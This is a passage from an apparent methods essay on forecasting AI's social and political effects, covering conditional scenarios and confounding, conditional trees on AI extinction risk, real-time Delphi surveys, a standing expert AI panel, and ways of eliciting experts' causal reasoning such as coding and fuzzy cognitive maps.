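Combining these answers into an unconditional forecast requires a probability for each scenario. The panel's 23 percent for rapid progress can't be used as that probability because it is a predicted share of votes. titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the best prediction of that share also depends on the scoring rule. The expert in the earlier example should answer 36 percent if the penalty is the squared error, and 20 percent, the share she expects in the more likely case, if it is the absolute error.

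The panel's answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI) give a rough idea of how likely it considers the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25 percent chance that they will agree by 2039. Multiplied together, these give about a 20 percent chance by 2039. The typical expert therefore probably considers the rapid scenario unlikely, since it also requires excellent robots and has a deadline of 2030. This would explain how the same experts could expect no change in the number of authoritarian states overall and still see a serious risk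 if progress is rapid.

### Why a conditional difference is not a causal effect

Experts expected cybercrime losses in 2031 to be 52 percent higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. This difference may not measure the damage that faster AI would do, because their forecasts for 2026 also differed between the two scenarios. In May and June 2026, they forecast losses for that year of $31 billion if progress by 2030 turned out to be rapid and $25 billion if it turned out to be slow. The AI systems of 2030 can't affect losses in 2026. Faster progress during the rest of 2026 could explain part of the gap, but assuming rapid progress by 2030 also gives experts reason to revise their view of the present. For example, they might infer that criminals already have better tools than they had thought.

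Alexander (2026) gives an example from politics in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Voters may elect Democrats in 2026 because the economy is already bad, and it may still be bad in 2027. A bad economy is then more likely after a Democratic win, even if the Democrats did nothing to cause it. The earlier slump is a confounder, a factor that influences both the condition and the outcome.

Confounding could affect the forecasts of authoritarianism in the same way. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and in 40 of them the great powers are intense rivals. Rivalry leads governments to spend heavily on AI and also gives them an excuse to suppress opposition. Assume AI itself has no effect on democracy.

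| | Futures | Futures in which democracies fail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI, intense rivalry | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Rapid AI, little rivalry | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Slower AI, intense rivalry | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Slower AI, little rivalry | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Democracies fail in 9 of the 30 futures with rapid AI progress (30 percent) and in 13 of the 70 others (19 percent). An expert who understood this world perfectly would therefore give democratic failure a higher probability conditional on rapid progress, even though slowing AI down would not prevent any of the failures.

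Comparing forecasts for slow and fast AI progress can also understate any harm from faster progress. A war that cut off the supply of computer chips, for example, would slow AI and might weaken democracy too. Some slow-progress futures would then look bad for reasons unrelated to AI.

In the example, a researcher can remove the bias by asking about rivalry as well, because at any given level of rivalry, failure is equally likely with rapid and slower AI. As Alexander explains, a causal forecast is basically a combination of such conditional forecasts. But ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. AI forecasters could answer them all, although their skill at conditional questions is still uncertain.

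Someone also has to choose the factors, and *Prediction Markets are Confounded* warns that people will disagree about which confounders exist and which to condition on. Adding factors isn't always an improvement. For example, if rapid AI progress makes the great powers more hostile to each other, holding their rivalry constant removes part of AI's real effect.

How much this matters depends on the decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of choosing policies by conditional prediction markets, uses the example of vitamin D. People with high levels have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A life insurer could still use vitamin D levels to estimate a customer's risk, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it would need to know what the vitamin itself does. Similarly, a pension fund preparing for rapid AI progress can use the forecast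 of 95 years whatever the reason for the longer lives, but a government deciding whether to speed up or slow down AI needs a causal estimate.

### Different worlds under one label

Experts also have to fill in whatever a scenario leaves out. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. One expert may picture a rapid scenario in which two companies control the best systems, and another one in which everyone has cheap AI under strict laws. Their forecasts of political freedom will then differ even if they agree about cause and effect.

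Assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming slow progress, the figure was 2 percent. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything so deadly happened. In the rapid-progress scenario, these experts were in effect assuming a strong government response, which the scenario doesn't mention.

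The scenarios also end in 2030, while some of the questions concern 2100. Progress that is slow until 2030 could speed up later. The median expert on the panel expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century, so the forecast of 85 years for the slow scenario probably takes into account decades of advanced AI. If so, the ten-year gap in life expectancy is the difference between getting advanced AI early and getting it late, which is smaller than the difference between having it and never having it.

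Adding detail would make the scenarios less ambiguous, though never as precise as the climate study's temperature bands. But each added detail makes a scenario less likely and creates more versions to ask about.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. At most one scenario will come true, so the forecasts for the others will remain untested. If progress is slow, nobody will find out whether the experts were right about democracy under rapid progress, so they can make dramatic forecasts about it with little risk to their records. Even if progress is rapid, researchers won't see what would have happened under slow progress, so they won't know the difference between the two.

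Computer games avoid this problem because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to measure the causal effect. Alexander reports that Forecasting Research Institute staff are testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. These tests may show how much harder causal questions are than conditional ones, but they can't verify a causal claim about AI and democracy.

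### Conditional trees

Confounding matters less to a researcher who only wants to know which events to watch for. A falling barometer is a useful warning of a storm even though it doesn't cause one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for warning signs of human extinction caused by AI before 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branch is an event that may or may not happen. The events don't have to cause the final outcome, but the outcome's probability changes depending on which of them happen.

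The researchers built their trees in five steps:

1. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and asked for the probability of extinction.
2. Interviewees named events, often for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would change this probability substantially. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, in some cases on the assumption that an earlier event had happened. Interviewees also gave their new probability of extinction if it did happen.
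3. A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria.
4. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Their quick answers, together with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, helped the researchers choose 13 questions for a longer survey, including two from forecasting platforms.
5. The superforecasters and 11 experts concerned about AI risk estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their minds. The experts answered only some of the questions.

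The longer survey also had a coherence check. The probability of extinction can't be smaller than the probability of an event multiplied by the probability of extinction if that event happens, and the software prompted anyone whose answers broke this rule to revise them.

McCaslin and colleagues then ranked the questions by value of information, the amount by which someone expects the answer to change their belief. Let *b* be a person's current probability of extinction and *c* the probability of the event. Let *y* be the new probability of extinction if the event happens, and *n* the new one if it doesn't. The value is

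*V* = *c* × *D*(*y*, *b*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*n*, *b*),

where *D* measures the size of a change of belief from *b* to *a*:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* × ln(*a* ÷ *b*) + (1 − *a*) × ln((1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*)).

*V* is largest when the answer to a question would settle the matter, and it then equals −*b* × ln(*b*) − (1 − *b*) × ln(1 − *b*). Dividing *V* by this maximum gives the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

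One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1 percent chance and a particular event a 0.5 percent chance, but would have raised the chance of extinction to 10 percent if the event happened. By the weighted-sum formula, *n* must be about 0.05 percent. *V* is then about 0.0020, out of a maximum of about 0.0079, so answering the question would remove 25 percent of this person's uncertainty. So a very unlikely event can be highly informative if it would change someone's forecast enough.

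The researchers called the event an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It would count as having happened if, by 2030, AI systems in some country kept at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze assets that affected at least 1 percent of the population for over a year. Similar thresholds applied to travel, internet access, housing and jobs. The question ranked first among those for 2030 for both superforecasters and experts. But it removed an average of only 3.55 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and the one person in the example accounted for about 3.1 points of that. No difference in average informativeness between questions was statistically significant, so the rankings are only suggestive.

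A question about slower decline ranked low. It asked whether, by 2050, charitable giving would fall dramatically in the United States, corruption would rise dramatically there or in Europe, or autocracy would increase dramatically worldwide. Both groups expected the answer to remove only about 0.25 percent of their uncertainty. The ranking measures only how informative a question is about extinction, so a low rank doesn't mean that they thought such a decline unimportant. If the final outcome were citizens' influence over government in 2100, the same question might rank near the top. Researchers studying diffuse risks could use the method, but they would have to choose their own final outcome and build new trees.

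The method seems to produce more informative questions. On average, superforecasters rated the tree questions for 2030 nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The comparison is a little unfair, since platforms don't choose questions for their relevance to extinction, and the interviews and question writing took a lot of work.

Working through a tree may also change people's estimates. Seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events and saw the overall risk of extinction that their answers implied. Two ended up with estimates about four times as high as their earlier ones, although McCaslin and colleagues note that events in the intervening months could also explain the increase.

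Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasting. Once the questions for 2030 have answers, researchers can check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

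## Can repeated surveys of one panel track slow change?

Researchers have to survey the same forecasters again to find out whether they change their minds. Expert opinion about the future can change independently of the world. Repeated surveys can track that opinion and, if they include questions about present conditions, can also track the world as experts see it.

AI might slowly reduce entry-level hiring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from late 2025. People with at most a year's experience made up 15 percent of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2023, but only 7 percent by the time of the survey. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7 percent through 2040. If it falls to 4 percent in 2028 and the researchers repeat the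 question, experts who still forecast 7 percent for 2040 must think the fall is temporary, while those who now forecast 3 percent expect it to last. The forecasts could also drop to 3 percent while the actual share stays at 7 percent, which would show a change only in the experts' opinions.

Recorded opinion can also go out of date quickly. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. According to a note below the report, that was five problems out of 15, and earlier systems had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looks. Even so, the 2030 forecast was obsolete almost at once, and the record doesn't show what the experts thought afterwards.

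### Delphi without rounds

One way to keep the record current is to leave the survey open. Theodore Gordon, co-author of the 1964 RAND study, developed real-time Delphi with the software developer Adam Pease and introduced it in 2006. Gordon and Pease, in *RT Delphi*, tried it on a question about priorities in counterterrorism. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, describes how it works:

1. A respondent opens an online questionnaire and enters their answers.
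2. The software recalculates the group's average or median, shows it to the respondent and asks for the reasons behind their answers.
3. The respondent can read everyone else's reasons and change any answer immediately.
4. When the respondent comes back, a minute or a day later, the form shows their earlier answers and the current group figures, which may have moved in the meantime.

A conventional Delphi usually asks only people with extreme answers for their reasons, but in Gordon's description, the real-time version asks everyone. The software can also sort the answers into five equal bands. In one of his examples, 60 answers have an average of about 47, but 14 are below 28 and 15 are above 64. A respondent who saw only the average would not know how divided the group was.

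Who answers first matters because the group figure changes with every answer. Suppose four experts would independently forecast labor's share of income in 2050 at 40, 44, 56 and 60 percent, an average of 50. Also suppose that each expert after the first answers halfway between their own view and the average of the earlier answers.

| Order of arrival | Answers recorded | Group average |
|---|---|---|
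| Lowest first | 40, 42, 48.5, 51.75 | 45.6 |
| Highest first | 60, 58, 51.5, 48.25 | 54.4 |

The same four people produce averages almost nine points apart. If they all keep returning, and each time move to halfway between their original view and the current average, the group's average goes back to 50 whatever the order. The method therefore depends on repeat visits. The Millennium Project, an early user of real-time Delphi, encourages them.

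Late arrivals can easily outnumber early ones. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes a real-time Delphi of 110 experts on how COVID-19 would affect European football. Well over half joined more than three weeks after the launch. The researchers showed two arguments for and two against each statement to give everyone the same starting point. *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (Steiner, 2026) describes another remedy, hiding the group results until a set number of people have answered. *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for neonatal sepsis* explains that researchers can also display the number of answers so far, so that respondents can give less weight to an average based on five people.

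### Does the real-time version give the same results?

Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, judged the results of an early application comparable to those of the slower method, but he was assessing his own invention. Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, compared data from conventional and real-time studies. They examined three possible sources of difference: what respondents see at the start, the feedback, and the way people repeat their judgements. They found no statistically significant differences in the final results. However, they too were testing a version they had developed, and their tests could have missed a real difference.

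*Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, a later randomized trial, found larger differences. The trial randomly assigned 222 parents, healthcare providers and researchers to a three-round or a real-time Delphi. Both groups rated the importance of 92 outcomes for studies of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a brain disorder in newborns.

| | Three rounds | Real-time |
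|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 14 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Completed the survey | 60 people (54%) | 92 people (83%) |

The two groups reached different conclusions on 26 of the 92 outcomes (28 percent). The difference in format can't explain all of these disagreements, because two panels of about 111 people would disagree on some outcomes even if they used the same method. Dropout was also much higher in the three-round version, which may have changed who was left to decide.

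The trial's protocol, *Multi-Round compared to Real-Time Delphi for consensus in core outcome set*, adapts Gnatzy and colleagues' test of the feedback effect. In simplified notation, the model is

change = *b₀* + *b₁* × gap + *b₂* × format + *b₃* × format × gap,

where the gap is the distance between a participant's rating and the group's, and the format is 0 for three rounds and 1 for real-time. If *b₁* were 0.4, *b₃* were −0.3 and the other terms were zero, someone two points away from the group would move by 0.8 points in the three-round version and by only 0.2 in real time. In the trial, significantly fewer people changed their ratings after seeing the group's answers in the real-time version. One possible reason is that they had to decide on the spot, while the others had a week to think. This weakens the hope that repeat visits will cancel the effect of who came first, although people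 who ignore the group's figure can't be misled by it either.

Another drawback of using an open survey to track slow change is that it mixes answers of different ages. If half of a panel forecasts 50 percent in January and never returns, and the other half forecasts 40 percent in December, the December average is 45 percent, which reflects the panel's opinion in neither month. Researchers can avoid the problem by dating each answer and excluding old ones, or by running the survey in separate waves. Japan has long used separate waves. The foresight researcher Cuhls notes that it conducts a Delphi survey on the future of science and technology every five years.

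### A standing panel on AI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys its experts much more often. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Surveys are supposed to be monthly, but the first eight took about eleven months. Each has five or six forecasting questions and should take experts 30 to 40 minutes.

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Over half of the computer scientists and almost four-fifths of the economists are professors. Twenty of the industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group includes staff of Brookings, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment.

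| | Respondents | Payment per survey | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Members of the public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

Most members of the public on the panel had taken part in the institute's earlier research and been especially engaged in it. The researchers weight the public's answers to match the US population. There are also prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written reasons. Superforecasters spend twice as long as the experts for half the basic payment, so money is probably not their main motive.

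Most waves cover a new topic, such as robotics or security, so the panel has answered many of the questions only once. Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating questions in the second year but started a little earlier, in the eighth wave.

### When the median moves because people leave

The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, and by 4 percent between the second and third. In the third wave, the loss ranged from 1.7 percent among economists to 7.2 percent among policy experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts. If that was 23 percent fewer than in the first wave, the first wave had about 360, more than the 339 reported for all three waves together. This is probably because the two documents treat incomplete answers differently.

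Losses like these can move a panel's median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose seven experts forecast labor's share in 2050, and the two with the lowest forecasts leave before the second wave. The table shows what happens if the other five keep their forecasts, and what happens if they all lower them by five points.

| | First wave | Second wave, forecasts unchanged | Second wave, forecasts 5 points lower |
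|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 | 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 |
| Median of all who answered | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Median of the five who stayed | 55 | 55 | 50 |

If nobody changes their forecast, the full panel still appears to have become five points more optimistic. If everyone who stayed has become more pessimistic, the full panel shows no change. The last row uses a matched sample, limited to people who answered both times, and gives the right change in both cases.

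A matched sample describes only the people who stayed. The five who stayed had a first-wave median of 55, compared with 50 for the whole original panel, so their level is unrepresentative even though their change is correct. If the two who left have since become much more worried, the matched sample will miss that too. Researchers should therefore compare the first answers of those who left and those who stayed, as in a Delphi. *Core outcome research measures in anal cancer (CORMAC)*, a plan for a medical Delphi, gives each participant a number for this purpose.

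This problem is worse in surveys that draw a new sample each time, as the AI Impacts surveys do, because most respondents are different. Murphy and colleagues note that two earlier studies avoided this by finding people who had also answered a previous AI survey and comparing their answers to the two surveys.

### The Technological Richter Scale

In the summer of 2025, the panel's first survey asked how important AI will be by 2040. Nine months later, the eighth survey asked again. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their broad effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the top levels as follows:

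- **Level 7:** a technology of the decade, such as credit cards.
- **Level 8:** a technology of the century, such as electricity.
- **Level 9:** a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.
- **Level 10:** a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

Respondents divide 100 percent among the levels, and the researchers calculate each person's expected level. Someone who gives 30 percent to level 7, 50 percent to level 8 and 20 percent to level 9 has an expected level of 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9.

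A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, roughly two-thirds of those who took part in the early waves. The table gives their average expected levels and the public's.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Seventy-four percent of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. Fifteen percent raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point, so many of the larger changes canceled out. The overall rise of 0.20 is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, these percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9. For 200 experts, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.06, less than a third of the rise.

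The institute also reports which level each person considered most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". These changes look larger than the changes in the averages partly because a small shift in someone's probabilities can change which level they consider most likely. An expert who goes from 41 percent on level 7 and 40 percent on level 8 to the reverse has hardly changed her view but counts as having switched.

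### What the scale measures

The scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether the effect is good or bad. A world in which AI cures most diseases and one in which people have lost control of their governments could both be at level 9. A rise in the panel's average therefore doesn't show that experts have become more worried about gradual disempowerment.

The levels also have no units. One step up the earthquake scale means ten times the ground motion, but nobody has measured how much more important a technology of the century is than a technology of the decade. It is therefore unclear how much importance a rise of 0.20 represents. Averaging the levels assumes that the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 9 to 10.

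The panel's eighth survey included questions closer to a diffuse risk, about whether AI will make Americans better or worse at certain things over the next 20 years. About 58 percent of experts expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 37 percent of the public. But 68 percent of experts expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did 67 percent of the public and 51 percent of superforecasters. If the institute repeats these questions every year, the answers will show whether experts are becoming more worried about a particular loss. To learn whether the loss is happening, the institute would also need to ask about the present or use other data, such as surveys of how many close friends people have.

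### Other reasons why answers change

With a matched sample, researchers can rule out changes in who answered, but they still have to explain why the same people answered differently.

The obvious explanation for the rise on the Technological Richter Scale is news about AI. AI systems became more capable over the nine months, and both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on several benchmarks. News can also arrive while a survey wave is open. The eighth survey, open from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long they take human experts. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, the research organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered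 in the last three days could have known this, so researchers should compare early and late answers before treating a wave's answers as if they were all given at the same time.

A good forecaster should revise her estimates up about as often as down, because her current estimate should already reflect anything she expects. If she is confident that she will say 8.06 next spring, she should say it now. One upward revision by a whole panel proves little, since all its members saw the same events. Several in a row would suggest that the panel updates too slowly on new evidence, and that its next revision is likely to be upward too.

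Taking part can also change people's views. Panelists can read the Forecasting Research Institute's reports and compare their forecasts with everyone else's, so repeating a question resembles the second round of a slow Delphi study. In November 2025, between the two Richter scale surveys, the institute announced that the median expert expected AI to be a "technology of the century". By the following spring, more experts and superforecasters favored that level, and the gap between the two groups' averages had shrunk from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Some superforecasters may have moved toward the published answer, but that less easily explains why the experts' own average rose. Researchers could measure the influence of taking part by recruiting some new members each year and comparing their answers with those of long-standing members. To separate this influence from the effect of dropout, they would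 also have to check that the members who stayed had not been unusual from the start.

Fatigue is likely to grow over three years of surveys. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, warns that experts become more likely to drop out as the number of rounds increases. Those who stay may put in less effort, for example by repeating old answers without rethinking them, which would look like stable opinion. Murphy and colleagues record how long people spend on each survey and how much they write, and experts' reasons averaged 92 words in the first three waves. If time spent and length both fell steadily while the forecasts stopped changing, fatigue would be a plausible explanation.

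Finally, a question's meaning can change between waves. Murphy and colleagues summarize the panel's slow-progress scenario for 2030 as one with few improvements relative to today. An expert who read those words in 2028 would compare 2030 with much better systems than an expert in 2025 did. Changing the examples can also affect answers. The institute illustrated a technology of the millennium with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution in 2025, and with agriculture in 2026. Someone thinking of the printing press may set a lower bar for AI than someone thinking of agriculture. Researchers can prevent some of this drift by keeping the wording and examples fixed and by naming a year instead of "today". When they must change a question, they can randomly give half of the panel the old version and half the new one for a single wave. The difference between the halves estimates how much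 of the apparent change in opinion comes from the wording.

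## How can experts' causal reasoning be elicited?

Suppose two members of a standing panel, Nora and Paul, give the same forecast in every wave for how far voters' influence over government will fall by 2045. Nora thinks that automation will weaken workers' bargaining power, and that politicians will stop listening to people who can no longer threaten a strike. Paul thinks that automation will strengthen the bargaining power of the remaining workers, because they will be hard to replace. He expects voters' influence to fall anyway, because a government that can tax AI companies and automate its offices and army will need its citizens less. Nora would protect unions, while Paul would limit how far the state may automate itself. A policymaker who saw only their forecasts would not know that they disagreed.

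To find such differences, researchers can analyze what experts write, interview them, or help them turn their reasoning into a map or a probability model.

### Coding written reasons

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks for a written rationale with each forecast. Its first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of rationales, which would take about 113 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Experts and superforecasters wrote just over 600,000 words and the public wrote the rest, so counting reasons across all the rationales would mostly reflect the public's thinking.

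Murphy and colleagues compare the reasons people gave for high and low forecasts. For example, the median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2 percent between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued. Those with high forecasts argued that earlier technologies had changed office work without shrinking it, while those with low forecasts replied that AI can do the writing and analysis that office workers are paid for.

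This comparison can't distinguish people like Nora and Paul, who give the same number. One expert could arrive at 2 percent by expecting AI to destroy many jobs while the rest of the economy creates others, and another by expecting a weak economy and no effect from AI. Murphy and colleagues also plan to cluster panelists into "schools of thought" and study each school's rationales. But they would group panelists by their forecasts, so Nora and Paul could easily end up in the same school.

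To distinguish between experts' causal explanations, a researcher has to code their rationales, which means labeling the causal claims in each one regardless of the forecast. A codebook defines each label, such as "automation lowers workers' bargaining power", and gives examples. Coding involves many judgement calls, so a second person should code a sample independently. *Please explain your response*, a guide to this kind of analysis, emphasizes working with the second coder.

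Simple agreement between coders can mislead when a reason is rare. Suppose each coder finds the bargaining-power claim in 10 of 100 rationales, but they have only five of these in common. They agree on 90 rationales, including 85 in which neither found the claim. By chance alone they would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is

(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

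where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Language models can code far more text than people can, but the researcher still needs a sample coded by people to check the models' work. Two useful measures are recall, the share of the claims in the text that the model finds, and precision, the share of the model's claims that are actually in the text. Causal Map's *AI coding experiments synthesis* describes about 34 experiments from July 2026 on extracting causal claims, using 9 models and 22 versions of the instructions.

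A model that codes text well overall can still make important errors. *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites one study in which coding with a model's help reproduced over 90 percent of the researchers' sub-themes but sometimes missed rare ones. It also cites a study by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao in which the models' errors were related to who had written the text. If a model misreads economists more often than computer scientists, it will create a false difference between the two groups. Researchers should therefore check recall separately for each group and for rare reasons.

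### Reasons taken from podcasts

The closest recent work on AI's social effects uses public interviews instead of a panel. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two models worked independently and a third combined their results. The models broke each argument into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The paper then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled.

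On jobs, 48 percent of the root disagreements concerned forecasts, 38 percent causes, and only 7.5 percent current facts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio are a real counterpart to Nora and Paul. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labor market will recover without government help. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action, which no forecast could settle.

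Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. But they worked from summaries that the models had written, so they would not have noticed any argument the summaries left out. For 76 percent of the conclusions, the models had to infer at least one unstated premise by assuming that the speaker's argument was coherent, whereas an interviewer could have asked the speaker about it.

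### Mental-model interviews

Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a method for such interviews and described it in their 2002 book *Risk Communication*. They wanted to know what the public misunderstood about hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. The method has four main steps:

1. The researchers and specialists draw a diagram of everything that influences the risk.
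2. An interviewer begins with a very open request, such as "Tell me about radon", and asks people to say more about each thing they mention. Only later does the interviewer bring up topics from the diagram.
3. The researchers compare each transcript with the diagram and note what is missing, wrong or new.
4. A questionnaire for a larger sample shows how common each belief is.

The interview's open-ended beginning keeps interviewers from suggesting ideas to people. In the radon interviews, it revealed that some people thought the gas contaminated a house permanently. Someone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, however much else they know about it.

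An interviewer could ask Nora and Paul how AI might affect people's say in politics, and would probably soon hear about unions from Nora and tax revenue from Paul. The third step is harder because specialists have no agreed diagram of AI's effects on society. If Nora never mentions tax revenue, the researcher can note the gap but can't call it a mistake. The interviewer can then ask her whether she had rejected the idea or never considered it.

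### Fuzzy cognitive maps

An interview shows which causes an expert believes in, but not what those causes imply together. In a fuzzy cognitive map, the expert draws arrows between factors and gives each arrow a weight from −1 to 1. A positive weight means that more of the first factor leads to more of the second, and a negative weight means it leads to less. Experts often describe the weights with words such as "weak" or "strong", which the researcher turns into numbers.

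Here are the maps that Nora and Paul might draw:

| Link | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Automation → workers' bargaining power | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Workers' bargaining power → political influence | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Automation → political influence | 0 | −0.4 |

Each factor has a level between 0 and 1. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, give the usual rule for updating it. If *Cᵢ* is the current level of factor *i* and *eᵢⱼ* is the weight of its arrow to factor *j*, the new level of *j* is

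*Cⱼ* = Φ(Σ *Cᵢ* × *eᵢⱼ*),

where Φ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. This example uses Φ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−4*x*)), with *e* here the base of natural logarithms.

The researcher holds automation at 1 and starts the other two factors at 0.5. In Nora's map, bargaining power becomes Φ(−0.4) = 0.17 and political influence becomes Φ(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.77. In the next step, the lower bargaining power reduces political influence to Φ(0.6 × 0.17) = 0.60. After that, nothing changes. In Paul's map, bargaining power rises to 0.83, and political influence also settles at Φ(0.6 × 0.83 − 0.4) = 0.60.

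The researcher can now test policies by changing the maps:

| Final level of political influence | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Full automation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Full automation, bargaining power kept at 0.5 or more | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Full automation, direct effect on politics removed | 0.60 | 0.88 |

In Nora's map, protecting unions solves the whole problem and limiting the automation of the state has no effect. In Paul's map, protecting unions has no effect, but limiting the automation of the state leaves people with more influence than they had without automation.

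Arrows can also form loops, so a map can represent the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that economic and political losses reinforce each other. The values in a map with loops may never settle. In a 13-factor map of stroke risk that Adigun and colleagues use, blood pressure and diabetes keep rising and falling in turn.

A step has no fixed length, so the map can't show whether influence falls in five years or fifty, and a level of 0.60 has no unit. The results also depend on the formula. *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses a version that adds each factor's previous level to the sum. With the same weights and the same Φ, that version puts political influence above 0.99 for both experts, with or without automation, so the decline almost disappears. A researcher should try several formulas and report only the results that hold across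 them.

### Merging maps that disagree

The standard way to merge maps is to average the weights. For Nora and Paul, the arrow from automation to bargaining power becomes (−0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0, and the one from automation to political influence becomes −0.2. In the merged map, automation leaves bargaining power unchanged, which neither of them believes, and protecting unions has no effect. The final level is still 0.60, so the merged map seems to confirm their forecast.

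Experts also include different factors in their maps. Adigun and colleagues fill in zeros for any factor missing from an expert's map. If only one of five experts thinks of a link and gives it a weight of −0.5, the merged weight is −0.1, as if the other four had considered the link and found no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing every expert the full list of factors and asking about the gaps before averaging the maps.

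Adigun and colleagues also propose giving more weight to maps whose predictions differ most from the group's, arguing that these maps add the most information. They tested this on seven artificial experts, made by randomly altering the stroke map. The expert that started with half the total weight ended with 8 to 13 percent, depending on the starting conditions. This method protects dissenters, but it also gives more weight to experts who make unusual errors.

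*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that both the structure of AI risk scenarios and the values of key parameters are contested. When experts disagree about how a map should be structured, it is better to keep their maps separate and run each policy through all of them. Adopting both policies gives 0.77 in Nora's map and 0.88 in Paul's, so the two experts could support the package without settling who is right.

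### Bayesian networks

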